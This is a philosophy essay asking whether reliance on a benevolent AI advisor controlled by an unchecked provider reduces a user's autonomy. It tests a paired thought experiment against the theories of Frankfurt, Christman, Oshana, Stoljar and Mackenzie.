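# Relational Autonomy, Non-Domination and Reliance on AI Advisors

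## The question and the ideas it needs

Personal autonomy is governing one's own life or choices. On many accounts, it depends only on the person's mind, for example on whether she has reflected on her desires and endorses them. Relational theories, which feminist philosophers began to develop in the 1980s, make it depend partly on her standing in relation to other people. Republican theories, named after a tradition in political thought rather than a party, concern freedom. On these theories, a person who lives under someone else's unchecked power is unfree even if nobody ever uses that power.

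The disagreement bears on a fairly new kind of dependence, reliance on AI advisors. An AI advisor is an AI system that a person regularly consults about what to do, believe or want. Suppose the advisor is benevolent and has never steered her, but she has no control over it. Are the preferences she forms with its help any less her own?

### Ana and Bea

Imagine two women, Ana and Bea, with the same psychology and past. Each has spent several years discussing her career with an AI advisor. Their conversations match word for word, and each woman now wants to leave her law firm and teach in a primary school. Neither advisor ever pushed its user towards teaching or anything else.

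Ana and Bea differ in how much power they have over their advisors. Ana's provider, the company that runs her advisor, can change it at will. She has no check on the company and would not notice a change. Leaving would be hard because the advisor holds years of her notes and she has arranged her work around it. Bea's provider must tell her before changing her advisor and give her a chance to object, and she could move to another one in an afternoon.

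The case also requires that neither woman has thought about these arrangements. If Ana worried about her provider or withheld information from the advisor, her psychology would differ from Bea's, and that alone could explain a difference in their autonomy.

Four questions about the two women are easy to confuse: who has power over them, whether they are free, whether they are autonomous, and whether their preferences are authentic, meaning their own in the sense that matters for autonomy.

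As the case is described, Ana's provider has uncontrolled power over her advisor, meaning power she can neither direct nor check, and Bea's provider does not. Whether the women are free depends on what freedom is. If a person is free as long as nobody gets in her way, both women are free. A republican would reply that Ana lives under domination, which means being subject to someone else's uncontrolled power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not they use it.

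The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) makes the usual distinction between freedom and autonomy. Freedom concerns the ability to act without constraint, while autonomy concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires that move a person to act. The distinction is not sharp, because some "positive" conceptions of freedom amount to much the same thing as autonomy. In addition to authenticity, most theories of autonomy require competence, such as self-control and the capacity for rational thought. Someone may want something for reasons that are entirely her own and still lack the self-control to keep to a plan.

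The answers can therefore differ. A prisoner's desires may all be her own even though she is confined. A woman acting on a hypnotist's suggestion may meet no obstacle, though her desire came from him. So an argument that Ana lives under domination needs further premises to show that her wish to teach is less her own.

### Frankfurt's test and Christman's

Most of the later debate draws on two accounts of what makes a desire one's own. The older, Harry Frankfurt's from 1971, starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker has a first-order desire for a cigarette and may also have a second-order desire to be rid of that want. A second-order *volition* is a second-order desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves a person to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug while wishing that the craving did not move him, so he does not have the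 will he wants. Frankfurt's "wanton" has no second-order volitions, so, as course notes from Pomona College point out, there is nothing for his will to conform to.

Frankfurt first offered this as an account of free will. In his later articles, as Scanlon observes, he turned to the higher-order attitudes themselves and asked whether the person identifies with them wholeheartedly. One reason for the change was the threat of a regress. If a desire becomes mine because I endorse it with a second-order volition, something must make that volition mine too, and appealing to a third-order volition only raises the same question again. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Frankfurt answered that the series ends when the person commits herself without reservation and sees no reason to go on deliberating.

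That does not answer a second objection. A skilled hypnotist could install both the desire and the wholehearted endorsement of it, and the victim would still pass Frankfurt's test, because the test depends only on how her attitudes fit together now.

John Christman therefore added history. In his version of 1991, a desire is authentic if the person did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. His book *The Politics of Persons* (2009) replaced resistance with alienation. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, reproduces the full definition. It applies to a characteristic C, where C is one of the person's basic values or commitments, and she is autonomous with respect to C if:

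- she is competent to form effective intentions on the basis of C;
- she has the general capacity to reflect critically on C and on her other basic motives;
- were she to reflect on C at length, under varied conditions and in the light of an adequate description of how she came to have it, she would not be alienated from it;
- nothing distorts the reflection so imagined.

A person is alienated from C when they feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of their life. Mixed feelings are not enough. Christman chose this standard because he thought requiring wholehearted endorsement would be too demanding, since everyone has some inner conflict. Quante objects that the standard is now too low, because if only deep alienation counts against autonomy, the test gives little guidance on the many ordinary cases between wholehearted endorsement and wanting to be rid of C altogether.

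Ana and Bea get the same result on both men's tests. Their higher-order attitudes match, so if Bea identifies wholeheartedly with her wish to teach, Ana does too. Their histories also match, so if Bea could look back over hers without wanting to disown what it produced, so could Ana. The same holds for any inner-structure view, meaning any theory on which autonomy depends only on a person's psychology and its history. Ana and Bea are alike in both, so no such view can count one as more autonomous than the other.

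Christman's wording leaves room to argue that a description of Ana's past must mention what her provider could have done at any moment. He asks for an *adequate* description of the history, and in a looser summary he adds that the person reflects given her "position in the world". On the natural reading, though, the history of a preference covers only what produced it, and a power that nobody used played no part in that. If the description does include unused powers, and Ana would recoil on learning of them, then her autonomy depends on a fact about her provider, and the theory is no longer an inner-structure view.

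### The Deferential Wife

Feminist philosophers doubted such tests long before anyone consulted an AI advisor, and an example from Thomas Hill's 1973 paper *Servility and self-respect* did much to focus their doubts. Hill described a wife who is happy and proud to serve her husband. She buys the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants and gladly moves to a new city for his job. She does not defer in some matters so that he will defer in others. She "tends not to form her own interests, values, and ideals", and when she does form them, she counts them as less important than his.

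Hill was writing about moral character, and asked whether servility is a vice even when a person gives up only her own interests. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, he recalled suggesting that such a person fails to appreciate her equal basic rights as a human being. Later writers asked whether she is autonomous, and many doubted it.

She still does well on Frankfurt's test, because she has no second thoughts about her role and so identifies with it wholeheartedly. Andrea Westlund's *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* calls such extreme deference a pathology of agency that theories based on reflective endorsement generally fail to recognise. Adding history to the test does not fully solve the problem. Paul Benson made this point against Christman's earlier version with the example of a gifted eighteen-year-old student who feels bad about her looks and spends a great deal of time and money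 on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, he argues that she has internalised norms of beauty so deeply that she would probably not have resisted the process even if she had been aware of it. The same could be true of the wife.

Garnett argues in *Ghost-Written Lives* that the problem is general. People acquire deferential values through the same upbringing and education that give them all their other basic values, so the history of deferential values need not distinguish them from the rest. Human psychology is also flexible enough that almost any attitude can become part of someone's deepest self. So if autonomy is rule by the self, the deferential wife may well be autonomous. A theorist can avoid that result by declaring that certain values rule out autonomy whatever their place in the self, but must then explain why holding a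 mistaken value is a failure of *self-government* rather than some other kind of failure. Garnett instead distinguishes the choice from the life chosen. The wife may autonomously choose a deferential life, but in that life she is still ruled by another person's desires.

Some feminist philosophers accept that such a woman can be autonomous. Marilyn Friedman holds that even a wife who stays with an abusive husband can make that choice autonomously, if she stays because of religious norms she really cares about. Friedman still considers her less autonomous than a woman who rejects such norms.

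The example supports less than people sometimes conclude from it. The Deferential Wife troubles readers mainly because of her values and the low weight she gives her own interests. Garnett points out that her husband may have no power to coerce or obstruct her. In Ana's case, nothing is wrong with her attitudes, but the other party has a great deal of power over her. If a theorist concluded from the Deferential Wife that autonomy requires self-respect and added that requirement to Frankfurt's test, the test would still not distinguish Ana from Bea, who respect themselves equally.

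### How theories of autonomy differ

Three distinctions help in sorting the theories. The first is between global autonomy, which belongs to a person over her life as a whole, and local autonomy, which belongs to a single choice, preference or trait. An addicted smoker may run her life well but have no control over her smoking, in which case she has global autonomy but her smoking is not locally autonomous. Conversely, Ana's wish to teach might be locally autonomous while her dependence on the provider reduces her global autonomy.

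Theories of autonomy also differ over whether the content of a preference matters. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Christman's *The Politics of Persons* gives the example of a soldier whose code of honour demands unconditional obedience to orders. On a procedural view, he is autonomous if he came to the code, or would endorse it, through the right kind of reflection. On a substantive view, that is not enough. Strong substantive theories exclude certain contents outright, so a commitment to unconditional obedience could not be autonomous however he reached it. Weak substantive theories let him value what he likes but require certain attitudes towards himself, such as self-respect or trust in his own judgment. Proceduralists fear that substantive theories impose one idea of the good life and give others an excuse to override people who live differently. Their critics answer that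 reflection can leave oppression untouched if people reflect using standards they have absorbed from their oppressors.

The third distinction matters most for Ana and Bea. Nearly everyone now accepts that other people affect a person's autonomy, but they disagree about how. *Toward An Expressivist View of Women's Autonomy* (Martin 2024) illustrates the dispute with egalitarian relationships. On a causally relational view, a marriage between equals helps a woman develop the skills that autonomy needs, such as understanding her own desires and weighing alternatives. If she had those skills in an unequal marriage, she would be just as autonomous. On a constitutively relational view, equality could be part of autonomy itself, so that without it she would lack autonomy however good her skills were. Christman rejects making equality part of autonomy as "dangerous", because it rules out in advance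 counting any life of chosen deference to others as autonomous.

For a causal theorist, then, Ana's position is at most a risk. Her provider might some day use its power and damage her capacity to think for herself, but it has not done so yet, so she is as autonomous as Bea. Only some constitutive theories give grounds to disagree. Westlund's own theory is constitutively relational because it defines autonomy partly as a readiness to answer to other people's criticism, but that readiness is a disposition of the person, so Ana has it if Bea does. A theory can distinguish Ana's autonomy from Bea's only if it includes a condition outside the mind that can fail while the mind stays the same. Marina Oshana's theory includes one, because it requires that a person actually hold authority over the important matters in her life.

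Oshana's theory is about global autonomy, so even if it implies that Ana lacks global autonomy, it doesn't settle whether her wish to teach is autonomous. Susan Brison has proposed a condition that is both constitutive and local: to choose autonomously at a given time, a person must have a wide enough range of significant options at that time. Whether Ana fails this condition depends on how much the difficulty of leaving her advisor limits what she can do. Teaching and law are as open to her as to Bea, and the options she lacks are mostly about whom to consult.

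## Oshana: autonomy as authority over one's own life

Oshana first set out her theory in an article, *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998), and developed it in a book, *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006). In the book, she describes autonomy as a lasting condition of persons.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Oshana's definition, on which autonomous people hold "de facto power and authority" over the choices and actions that shape the course of their lives. In a chapter for Veltman and Piper's collection *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014), she added that an autonomous person has the ability to oversee the decisions, activities and relationships that are central to her life, the warrant to do so, and the power to act on that ability. A legal or moral right to run one's own affairs is not enough. A woman of sound judgment whose brother controls all her money has the ability,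 and the law may give her the warrant, but she lacks the power.

A political comparison helps to show the appeal of Oshana's view. Suppose the people of a colony approve of every decree from the imperial capital. They may be content and their approval thoughtful and sincere, but they do not govern themselves, because the capital would have issued the same decrees if they had objected. Oshana thinks of persons in much the same way. Frankfurt and Christman ask whether someone's desires are really hers, whereas Oshana asks who is in charge of her life. A person's desires can be in complete harmony even when someone else is in charge.

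### What the theory requires

Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, sorts the conditions in Oshana's book into internal ones, which concern the person's psychology, and external ones, which concern her social position. Oshana herself does not divide them so neatly.

| Condition | What it requires | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | She is aware of herself, can evaluate herself, and can reason critically and about means to her ends. | Psychological |
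| Acknowledgement | She recognises the central features of her identity as hers, even if she dislikes some of them. | Psychological |
| Self-worth | She regards herself as worthy of directing her own life. | Psychological |
| Procedural independence | Nothing has impaired her capacity to reflect. | Psychological, though other people can damage it |
| Regulative control | She can manage key parts of her life against people or institutions that might try to control her by coercion. | Social |
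| Adequate options | She has a real range of options, including at least one besides giving up her autonomy. Her being content with fewer does not make them adequate. | Social |
| Substantive independence | She has enough resources, can pursue goals that differ from those of people with authority over her, and does not have to answer for others' needs beyond what her role reasonably demands. | Mainly social |

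Parvin (2007), reviewing *Personal Autonomy in Society*, lists further social conditions: financial security, freedom from misinformation, and institutions that can secure all these things. He also quotes Oshana's requirement that a person be able to change her values and "alter significant relations in her life if she so chooses".

Oshana's clause about differing goals requires that a person be able to disagree with those who have power over her, and to act on that disagreement, "without risk of reprisal sufficient to deter her in this pursuit". She does not have to actually disagree. Small penalties need not violate the condition. An employee can still join a union if her manager would only give her a cold look for it, but she probably cannot if she would lose her job, and with it her home. The condition also covers an employee who has no interest in unions, because it concerns what would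 happen if she tried to join one.

Oshana's psychological conditions are in one respect weaker than Christman's, since she asks only that a person acknowledge a trait, even if the person feels alienated from it. Baumann illustrates the difference with two very competitive people, Hanna and Peter. Hanna is at ease with her competitiveness, but Peter feels alienated from his, so on Christman's view he is not autonomous with respect to it. If Hanna lives where everyone regards competition as indispensable and she has no realistic way to leave, then on Oshana's view she is not autonomous, because she could not give up competing even if she wanted to. Peter may be autonomous on this view despite his alienation if his social position is good enough.

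The theory also does not rule out particular values. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper, Oshana argues that an autonomous person can value a subordinate role, and can absorb oppressive norms unless doing so critically undermines the person's practical control over her life. The Deferential Wife's values would therefore not settle whether she is autonomous. We would also need to know what would happen if she stopped deferring.

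### Four people who accept their position

Oshana supports her social conditions mainly with examples of people who pass the psychological tests but seem to lack autonomy.

The first is a contented slave. We stipulate that his attitudes meet Christman's requirements, so he can reflect on his situation and does not feel alienated from it. But his position counts against him. As Baumann explains, the slave lacks regulative control, because he has no power to challenge people who might direct him against his wishes, and he has no adequate range of options. A free labourer could have the same attitudes and do the same work, but he could refuse an order and look for another employer. If we judge that only the labourer runs his own life, the difference must lie in their positions, because their attitudes are the same.

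The subservient housewife always does what others want, and they do not see her as someone who can choose for herself. She too may satisfy Christman's conditions. In Oshana's view she is not substantively independent, because others make her responsible for their needs in a way they have no right to. The example seems to restate the Deferential Wife, with the emphasis moved from what the woman wants to what others demand of her. It supports a social condition less strongly than the slave example does, because many readers will suspect that the housewife does not think herself worthy of directing her life, and Oshana already has a psychological condition that would explain the verdict that she is not autonomous. To isolate the social condition, we have to imagine a housewife with firm self-respect whose family would not let her refuse.

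Oshana makes that kind of stipulation explicit in the case of a woman living under the Taliban in Afghanistan before 2001, which Herr describes in detail in *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*. The woman has embraced subservience because she believes that the Quran requires it, and it may give her a sense of worth. Oshana allows that she is not weak-willed or low in self-esteem, can reflect critically, and accepts her role entirely voluntarily. But she cannot support herself or have legal custody of her children. She may not travel alone, she must wear a burqa in public, and she knows that any show of independence "invites punishment both swift and harsh". Oshana concludes that she is not autonomous. Westlund holds that such a woman can be autonomous if she is ready to answer to criticism.

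Herr doubts that many real women fit the description. She cites research by Elaheh Rostami-Povey, who found that the great majority of Afghan women resisted the Taliban's rules, openly or subtly, while the few who truly shared the ideology had higher status and helped enforce it on others. A thought experiment does not need real instances, but Herr's point makes this one harder to use, because a reader who denies that the woman is autonomous may unknowingly be doubting that anyone would freely accept such a life.

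The monk is the hardest of the four to classify. He entered a religious order freely and now lives in obedience to his superior. Under the conditions in Oshana's book, whether he still has authority over his life depends on what he could do if his faith changed. If the order would let him go and he could make a living outside, he can still alter the most significant relation in his life, and there is a good case for calling him autonomous even though he spends his days following orders. A monk whom the order could hold against his will, or who would leave it destitute and friendless, is much closer to the slave, even if he entered just as freely, for the same reasons, and remains just as devoted.

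Oshana's examples make it plausible that who runs a person's life can depend on her position, even when her attitudes stay the same. They less clearly support a thesis about *autonomy* because, as Baumann points out, people's intuitions about such cases depend on why they are interested in autonomy. Someone who wants to know whether the slave is morally responsible for what he does may call him autonomous. Oshana's examples are more persuasive to someone interested in the ideal of leading one's own life, who may not call him autonomous.

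The slave, the housewife and the woman under the Taliban also differ from Ana in that others are actively using power over them, through orders, demands or laws with penalties. One could accept Oshana's verdict on all three and still think that a power nobody uses does not affect autonomy.

### Whether the power must be used

For Oshana, regulative control is control against people who *might* attempt coercion. In her chapter in Veltman and Piper's volume, she writes that financial insecurity diminishes a person's autonomy if it leaves her unable to challenge "potential encroachments" by those with power over her. She adds that the practical control needed for autonomy "mandates the absence of domination", and that this holds whatever the person prefers.

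Her main example there is low-wage work in the United States, such as cleaning hotel rooms or waiting tables. A cleaner may be one pay packet away from homelessness and have a manager who has always treated her decently. Oshana would say the cleaner lacks autonomy even if he never exploits her, because he is in a position to do so and she would have little choice but to give in. A professor with a permanent post may have the same temperament and an equally decent head of department, but she could refuse such treatment without losing her home.

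Oshana's reason is that people live their lives over time, and what they can plan, hope for and expect depends on how secure their control is now. Oshana borrows from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum the idea that we must ask how well any valuable capability is protected against the market and other people's power. If the cleaner can carry out her plans only while her manager is in a good mood, he already has partial control over the direction of her life.

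Antti Kauppinen defends a similar view in *The Social Dimension of Autonomy*. He starts from Axel Honneth's theory that people need recognition from others to develop the self-confidence and self-respect that autonomy requires. Kauppinen objects that this kind of recognition affects people only through their experience, so the theory misses domination that its victims do not feel. He therefore makes a social standing free of domination part of autonomy itself. This helps with Ana, who does not feel dominated, but less than it may appear to. In the cases that lead him to this condition, domination *hinders* people from exercising their capacities, whereas nothing has hindered Ana so far.

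Everyone depends on people who could do them harm, including doctors, banks and employers, and if any such dependence destroyed autonomy, nobody would have it. Oshana accepts this and offers a three-step assessment to separate serious threats from ordinary ones:

1. Is a significant area of the person's life insecure, such as her choice of partner, whether to have children, or her career?
2. How much would she have to do to challenge the insecurity?
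3. What effect would this have on her, and what does it cost a person to have to struggle for control over that part of her life?

A patient depends on her surgeon in a highly significant area of her life, but she can usually ask for a second opinion, and the surgeon answers to a court and a professional body. The cleaner has far fewer protections. The assessment helps identify the relevant facts, but it does not yield a number or a sharp cut-off, and two people could apply it to the same case and disagree.

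### Ana and Bea

The two women have the same minds and histories, so only Oshana's social conditions could distinguish them, and some of those conditions do not. Both can choose between law and teaching, and both earn enough to live on. Neither provider makes demands on its user or would punish her for having goals different from its own. Ana's provider is less of a problem under the clause about reprisals than her law firm, which could damage her career if it took her departure badly.

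Oshana's three steps show that Ana and Bea differ in regulative control. Ana's career is one of the areas that Oshana names as significant, and her provider can alter the advisor she uses to think about it. Ana would have to notice an alteration before she could challenge it, and even if someone told her about it, she would find it hard to leave. Bea could object before the alteration was made and, if that failed, switch to another advisor.

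The third step is harder to apply. It makes better sense to consider how hard it would be for each woman to regain control if she needed to, and it would be much harder for Ana. Ana has never struggled with her provider, so if only actual difficulties counted, neither she nor Bea would have any. But the cleaner with the decent manager would then pass this step too, which Oshana plainly does not intend.

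A critic could reply that the provider's power is of the wrong kind, because regulative control, as Oshana defines it, protects people against *coercive* control. A provider that changed Ana's advisor would not be threatening her or blocking her way. At most it would be changing what she believes and wants. But Oshana's theory covers more than threats. In an earlier discussion that Herr quotes, she lists manipulation beside intimidation among the external obstacles to autonomy, and Parvin includes freedom from misinformation among her conditions. Ana has not been manipulated or misinformed, but she has no protection against the provider doing either, while Bea has some.

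Oshana's theory therefore gives a reason to call Ana less autonomous than Bea, and no inner-structure view can supply that reason. But Oshana does not require complete control, and Ana keeps a great deal. She can resign, apply for a teaching course, or discuss her choice with a friend who has never used an AI advisor. The slave has no comparable control. If Ana consults the advisor about her career and little else, the natural verdict is that her autonomy is somewhat diminished. If she relies on it for nearly every important decision, and could hardly make one without it, the theory supports the stronger claim that she no longer has authority over her life as a whole.

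### Giving up authority

On Oshana's account, Ana would still lack autonomy even if nobody made her use the advisor, because a person can freely make a choice that leaves her without authority over her life afterwards. Oshana allows that the first decision of the woman under the Taliban to accept her role might have been autonomous, but denies that the life that followed was.

She applies the same reasoning to a real case in her chapter for Veltman and Piper. Shakila, an eight-year-old Afghan girl, was held captive for a year after armed men took her as compensation for a wrong her uncle had committed. Oshana says it would have made no practical difference if Shakila had been somewhat older and had agreed. Conversely, Oshana mentions a woman who longs to surrender to her husband's direction but keeps failing because she so plainly runs her own life. This woman is autonomous although she would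 rather not be. Critics call such a theory perfectionist and fear that it invites paternalism. But Oshana does not claim that autonomy is the only thing worth having, and a person may have good reasons to give some of it up.

Like the monk, Ana entered the relationship freely and is content with it. But the monk knows whom he obeys and what he has given up, and he chose the order partly because it would direct him. Ana wanted help with her career. She never decided to give her provider power over her and, in the case as described, has not thought about it. If someone can give up authority autonomously, the monk is a much better example of this than Ana is.

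The monk has also given up more. His superior tells him when to rise and what work to do, while Ana's provider has never told her to do anything. So Ana may have more authority over her daily life, even though the monk may have the stronger claim to have *chosen* his position autonomously. How easily each can leave is a separate consideration. On Oshana's conditions, a monk who can walk out tomorrow and find work is more secure than a user who would lose years of notes by leaving her advisor and would not know when she had reason to go.

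### Ana's life and Ana's wish to teach

All of this concerns Ana's life, or a large part of it, not her wish to teach. Baumann reports that Oshana sees no "natural transition" from the autonomy of particular desires, which depends on a person's psychology, to the autonomy of a person living among others. Having authentic desires is not enough to give a person authority over her life and, by the same reasoning, lacking that authority does not show that any given desire is inauthentic.

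Suppose the contented slave loves music and sings whenever he is alone. His master could forbid it, so even his singing is insecure, but his love of music still seems to be his own. Oshana's own condition on identity, that a person acknowledge its central features, gives no reason to deny this. Ana can acknowledge her wish to teach as readily as Bea can.

Someone who believes that Ana's wish to teach is less her own must therefore add to Oshana's theory a premise linking how secure a person's position is to whether her wants are her own. They would have to explain why the provider's power makes Ana's wish less her own when the master's power does not do the same to the slave's love of music. One difference is that Ana formed her wish in conversation with the advisor, which the provider controls.

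## Mackenzie and Stoljar: autonomy in several dimensions

Whereas Oshana's theory concerns a person's life as a whole, the relational theorists Natalie Stoljar and Catriona Mackenzie deal more directly with particular preferences. Stoljar argues that some preferences fail to be autonomous because of the social norms behind them. Mackenzie divides autonomy into three dimensions and places authenticity in only one.

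### What "relational" covers

In 2000 Mackenzie and Stoljar edited *Relational Autonomy*, a collection of feminist essays. Many feminists had distrusted the ideal of autonomy because, as Stoljar recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they associated it with the "self-made man" who needs nobody, and with a picture of people as atoms, unchanged by their relationships. If autonomy meant self-sufficiency, anyone who built her life around caring for others would fall short of it. Mackenzie and Stoljar took this criticism seriously but wanted to revise the concept rather than abandon it, because feminists needed it to explain how oppression affects people's choices.

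"Relational autonomy" became the name for a family of views. All hold that relationships, class, race and history shape people, but only some are constitutively relational. Diana Meyers and Trudy Govier hold causal views. Meyers treats autonomy as a set of skills for discovering, defining and directing oneself, which a girl's upbringing may strengthen in some respects and stunt in others. Govier adds that a person must trust her own judgment, and points out that victims of rape and incest often blame themselves and lose that trust.

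Carolyn McLeod goes further and requires justified self-trust, which someone who badly overrates her own competence lacks, however confident she feels. Oshana goes further still and requires actual power. A philosopher can therefore reject all of Oshana's social conditions and still hold a relational theory.

### Stoljar on oppressive norms

Stoljar's own essay in the collection, *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition*, defends the intuition that a preference is not autonomous if it comes from oppressive norms that the person has internalised. Benson's example of a student who spends a lot of time and money on her looks shows why the intuition is hard to explain, since she may have reflected on her beauty treatments and endorsed them. Benson later suggested that people like her lack a sense of their own worth, in particular a sense that they are competent to answer for what they do. Stoljar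 replied that the student may have plenty of confidence that she can answer for her treatments, because she can defend them by the fashion industry's standards, which she believes properly apply to her. Her reflection and her confidence both rely on the norm that caused the problem, so neither will expose it.

A theory that keeps the intuition must therefore address the norms themselves. In a note to her later chapter for Veltman and Piper, Stoljar accepts Benson's criticism that her essay failed to distinguish two ways of doing so. The strong substantive way rules out certain preferences because of their content. The other requires an ability to recognise and apply the right norms, though a person with this ability may still choose badly. Whatever her preferences, the student might lack this ability because she cannot see that her looks have no bearing on her worth.

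The later chapter deals with adaptive preferences, which people form by fitting what they want to what they can get. In the standard example, from the philosopher Jon Elster, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides he does not want them. Similarly, a girl in a patriarchal household may come to prefer housework because nothing else is open to her. Stoljar finds two accounts of such preferences in Elster's work.

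The first explanation is that the fox's preference comes from a faulty process. He changes his mind unconsciously, to escape the discomfort of wanting what he cannot have. Elster contrasts him with a farm labourer who moves to a factory in the city and comes to like city life permanently. The labourer also wants what he has, but he has learned to want it through experience. Stoljar argues that a procedural theory cannot fully explain why the faulty process damages autonomy without drawing on a moral theory.

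On the second account, the problem lies in the person's options. She has adjusted her preference because the options she would choose in better conditions are not available to her, so she lacks the freedom to do otherwise. Stoljar considers this a moral test, and argues that the people who fail it are the same people whom well-known substantive theories count as less autonomous. An option can be unavailable because of what the person would lose by choosing it, even if nobody has forbidden it. For example, a woman who would lose her home and her children if she defied a norm is hardly free to defy it.

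Some philosophers reply that such a woman is sensibly making the best of a bad situation. Uma Narayan describes the Pirzadi women of a Sufi community in India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They know that this limits their education and movement, but they value the standing it gives them. Stoljar accepts that people in such positions may weigh costs and benefits well, but she thinks this shows only that they are competent, and that autonomy may require more, such as an adequate range of options. Serene Khader disputes her conclusion that adaptive preferences of this kind impair autonomy.

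Stoljar's arguments can raise a doubt about Ana's wish to leave law and teach small children. If Ana has absorbed the idea that looking after children is proper work for a woman, her wish resembles the student's, but then so does Bea's. Both women would have learned the norm from the society they grew up in, and Bea's power over her advisor does not remove it.

Ana and Bea differ in their freedom to do otherwise, because Ana cannot leave her advisor without losing years of notes. But Ana probably has not adapted to being stuck. Bea has the same attitudes and stays even though she could leave in an afternoon, which suggests that Ana would stay too if leaving were easy. Someone could insist that autonomy requires the freedom to do otherwise even if a person would never use it. Ana's use of the advisor would then be less autonomous than Bea's, but her wish to teach would not be, since she could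 drop it and stay in law as easily as Bea could.

### Mackenzie's three dimensions

Mackenzie begins *Three Dimensions of Autonomy*, her chapter for Veltman and Piper, by observing that philosophers have long traded counterexamples without agreeing on a theory of autonomy. She thinks one reason is that they treat autonomy as a single thing with a single set of necessary and sufficient conditions.

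Mackenzie sympathises with Oshana's view that people under others' control do not run their own lives. But she thinks Oshana goes too far in concluding that they are not self-governing, because many people under severe constraint plainly are. A political prisoner may hold to her convictions through ten years in a cell and refuse to inform on her friends. She governs herself, although other people determine almost everything about how she lives. Mackenzie therefore separates self-determination from self-governance and adds a third dimension, self-authorization.

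| Dimension | What it involves | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Having the freedom and opportunity to make and carry out important choices about what to value, who to be and what to do | *Freedom:* political and personal liberties, including freedom from coercion, manipulation and exploitation. *Opportunity:* access to a wide enough range of worthwhile ways to live. |
| Self-governance | Having the skills to make choices, and act on them, in keeping with one's identity and commitments | *Competence:* skills of reasoning, self-control, emotion, imagination and conversation. *Authenticity:* one's choices, values and reasons are one's own. |
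| Self-authorization | Regarding oneself as having the authority to direct one's own life | *Accountability:* readiness to answer to others for one's reasons. *Self-evaluative attitudes:* appropriate self-respect, self-trust and self-esteem. *Social recognition:* others regard one as an autonomous agent. |

Authenticity falls under self-governance, next to competence. For its content Mackenzie favours Christman's test of non-alienation.

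All the conditions come in degrees. Mackenzie places *programmatic* autonomy between local and global autonomy. It concerns one domain of life, such as work, family or money. A woman may have a great deal of it at work but be dominated at home.

The dimensions also affect one another. A girl with few opportunities may stop imagining any other life, in which case her lack of self-determination has damaged her self-governance. Mackenzie describes this dependence as causal, so a restriction that hasn't affected someone's skills or values leaves her self-governance unchanged.

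### A split verdict on Ana

Ana and Bea are equally self-governing. They have the same skills and get the same result on Christman's test, so Ana's wish to teach is as authentic as Bea's.

Mackenzie includes freedom from manipulation among the conditions of self-determination, and nobody has manipulated Ana. Ana therefore has less self-determination than Bea only if this freedom includes some protection against manipulation. Mackenzie does not say this explicitly, but there are good grounds for reading her that way. She counts domination among the things that can thwart autonomy, and she means self-determination to capture what is right in Oshana's view. On this reading, Ana has less self-determination than Bea but the same self-governance.

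The difference between Ana and Bea is probably small. Mackenzie gives opportunities priority over freedoms because she thinks the freedoms that matter are those that open up worthwhile opportunities. Ana has the same opportunities as Bea, except that she lacks control over her advisor. If Ana consults the advisor only about work, the loss is programmatic.

A critic might object that Mackenzie never says whether Ana is autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises similar doubts about whether each dimension is necessary for autonomy and whether someone with only one could be fully autonomous. Mackenzie replies that the concept of autonomy serves different purposes in different practices, so it need not have a single underlying idea. For a patient deciding about treatment, self-governance and self-authorization may matter most. For democratic citizenship, she suggests that we might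 demand extensive liberties and opportunities but set a low bar for self-governance.

This makes the split verdict useful. A head teacher who receives Ana's application should treat it as the considered decision of a self-governing adult, exactly as she would Bea's. A legislator deciding how much power providers should have over their users has reason to care about Ana's self-determination. Neither needs an overall score. The drawback is that Mackenzie's theory doesn't support the argument that Ana's wish is inauthentic because her position is insecure.

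### When the advisor seems the better judge

Self-authorization becomes important if a user starts to regard her advisor as a better judge of her life than she is. Suppose a friend asks Ana why she wants to teach, and she can only answer that the advisor thinks it would suit her. She might reason well about everything else and not feel alienated from the wish, but she would no longer regard herself as the person whose reasons settle the matter.

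Mackenzie allows autonomous people to rely on authorities. She disagrees with Martha Nussbaum, who holds that autonomy excludes treating God as a necessary part of the justification of morality. Mackenzie's reason is that a believer can be ready to explain her commitments and to defend or revise them under questioning. Only dogmatic faith is incompatible with self-authorization, since it bypasses the believer's own reflection by appealing to authority. The same distinction applies to an advisor. Ana can accept what it tells her about training courses, and even about her temperament, as long as she can say why she trusts it and would take a friend's objection seriously.

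Mackenzie also asks only for *appropriate* self-trust. An advisor may be the better judge of how many schools are hiring, and deferring to it about that is no failing. She admits that she has not explained how to tell appropriate attitudes from misplaced ones. This gap is significant for AI advisors, because an advisor that is usually right gives its user good evidence that she should distrust herself. She could then move from reasonably deferring to it about facts to deferring to it about what she ought to care about.

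Benson gives an example of how self-trust can collapse for what look like good reasons. A passionate, excitable woman is married to a doctor, who treats her temperament as a sign of mental instability. She comes to doubt her own sanity because she trusts her husband and the medical science behind his judgment. Her ability to reason is intact, but Benson argues that she has lost autonomy along with her sense of her own worth. An advisor with a reputation for expertise might have a similar effect on its users, even if nobody intended it.

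If Ana and Bea both came to defer in this way, Bea would lose as much self-authorization as Ana, since being able to change advisors does not help someone who would defer to the next one just as readily. Among these conditions, they might differ only in social recognition. Bea's provider has to hear her objections and so, arguably, treats her as someone with a say. But Mackenzie introduces recognition chiefly because a person's attitudes towards herself depend on it. It is unclear whether Mackenzie would count a lack of recognition that Ana has never noticed and that has not affected how she sees herself.

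### Dependence that builds autonomy

Relational theorists regard dependence as compatible with autonomy. Jennifer Nedelsky argues that people become autonomous through their relationships with parents, teachers, friends and others they love, and could not do so in isolation. Mackenzie argues that adults, too, learn much of what they know about themselves by talking to others, and that they need support, which she calls "scaffolding", from other people and institutions to keep up the skills of self-governance. She insists that no condition of autonomy should conflict with the ordinary facts of human dependence and care.

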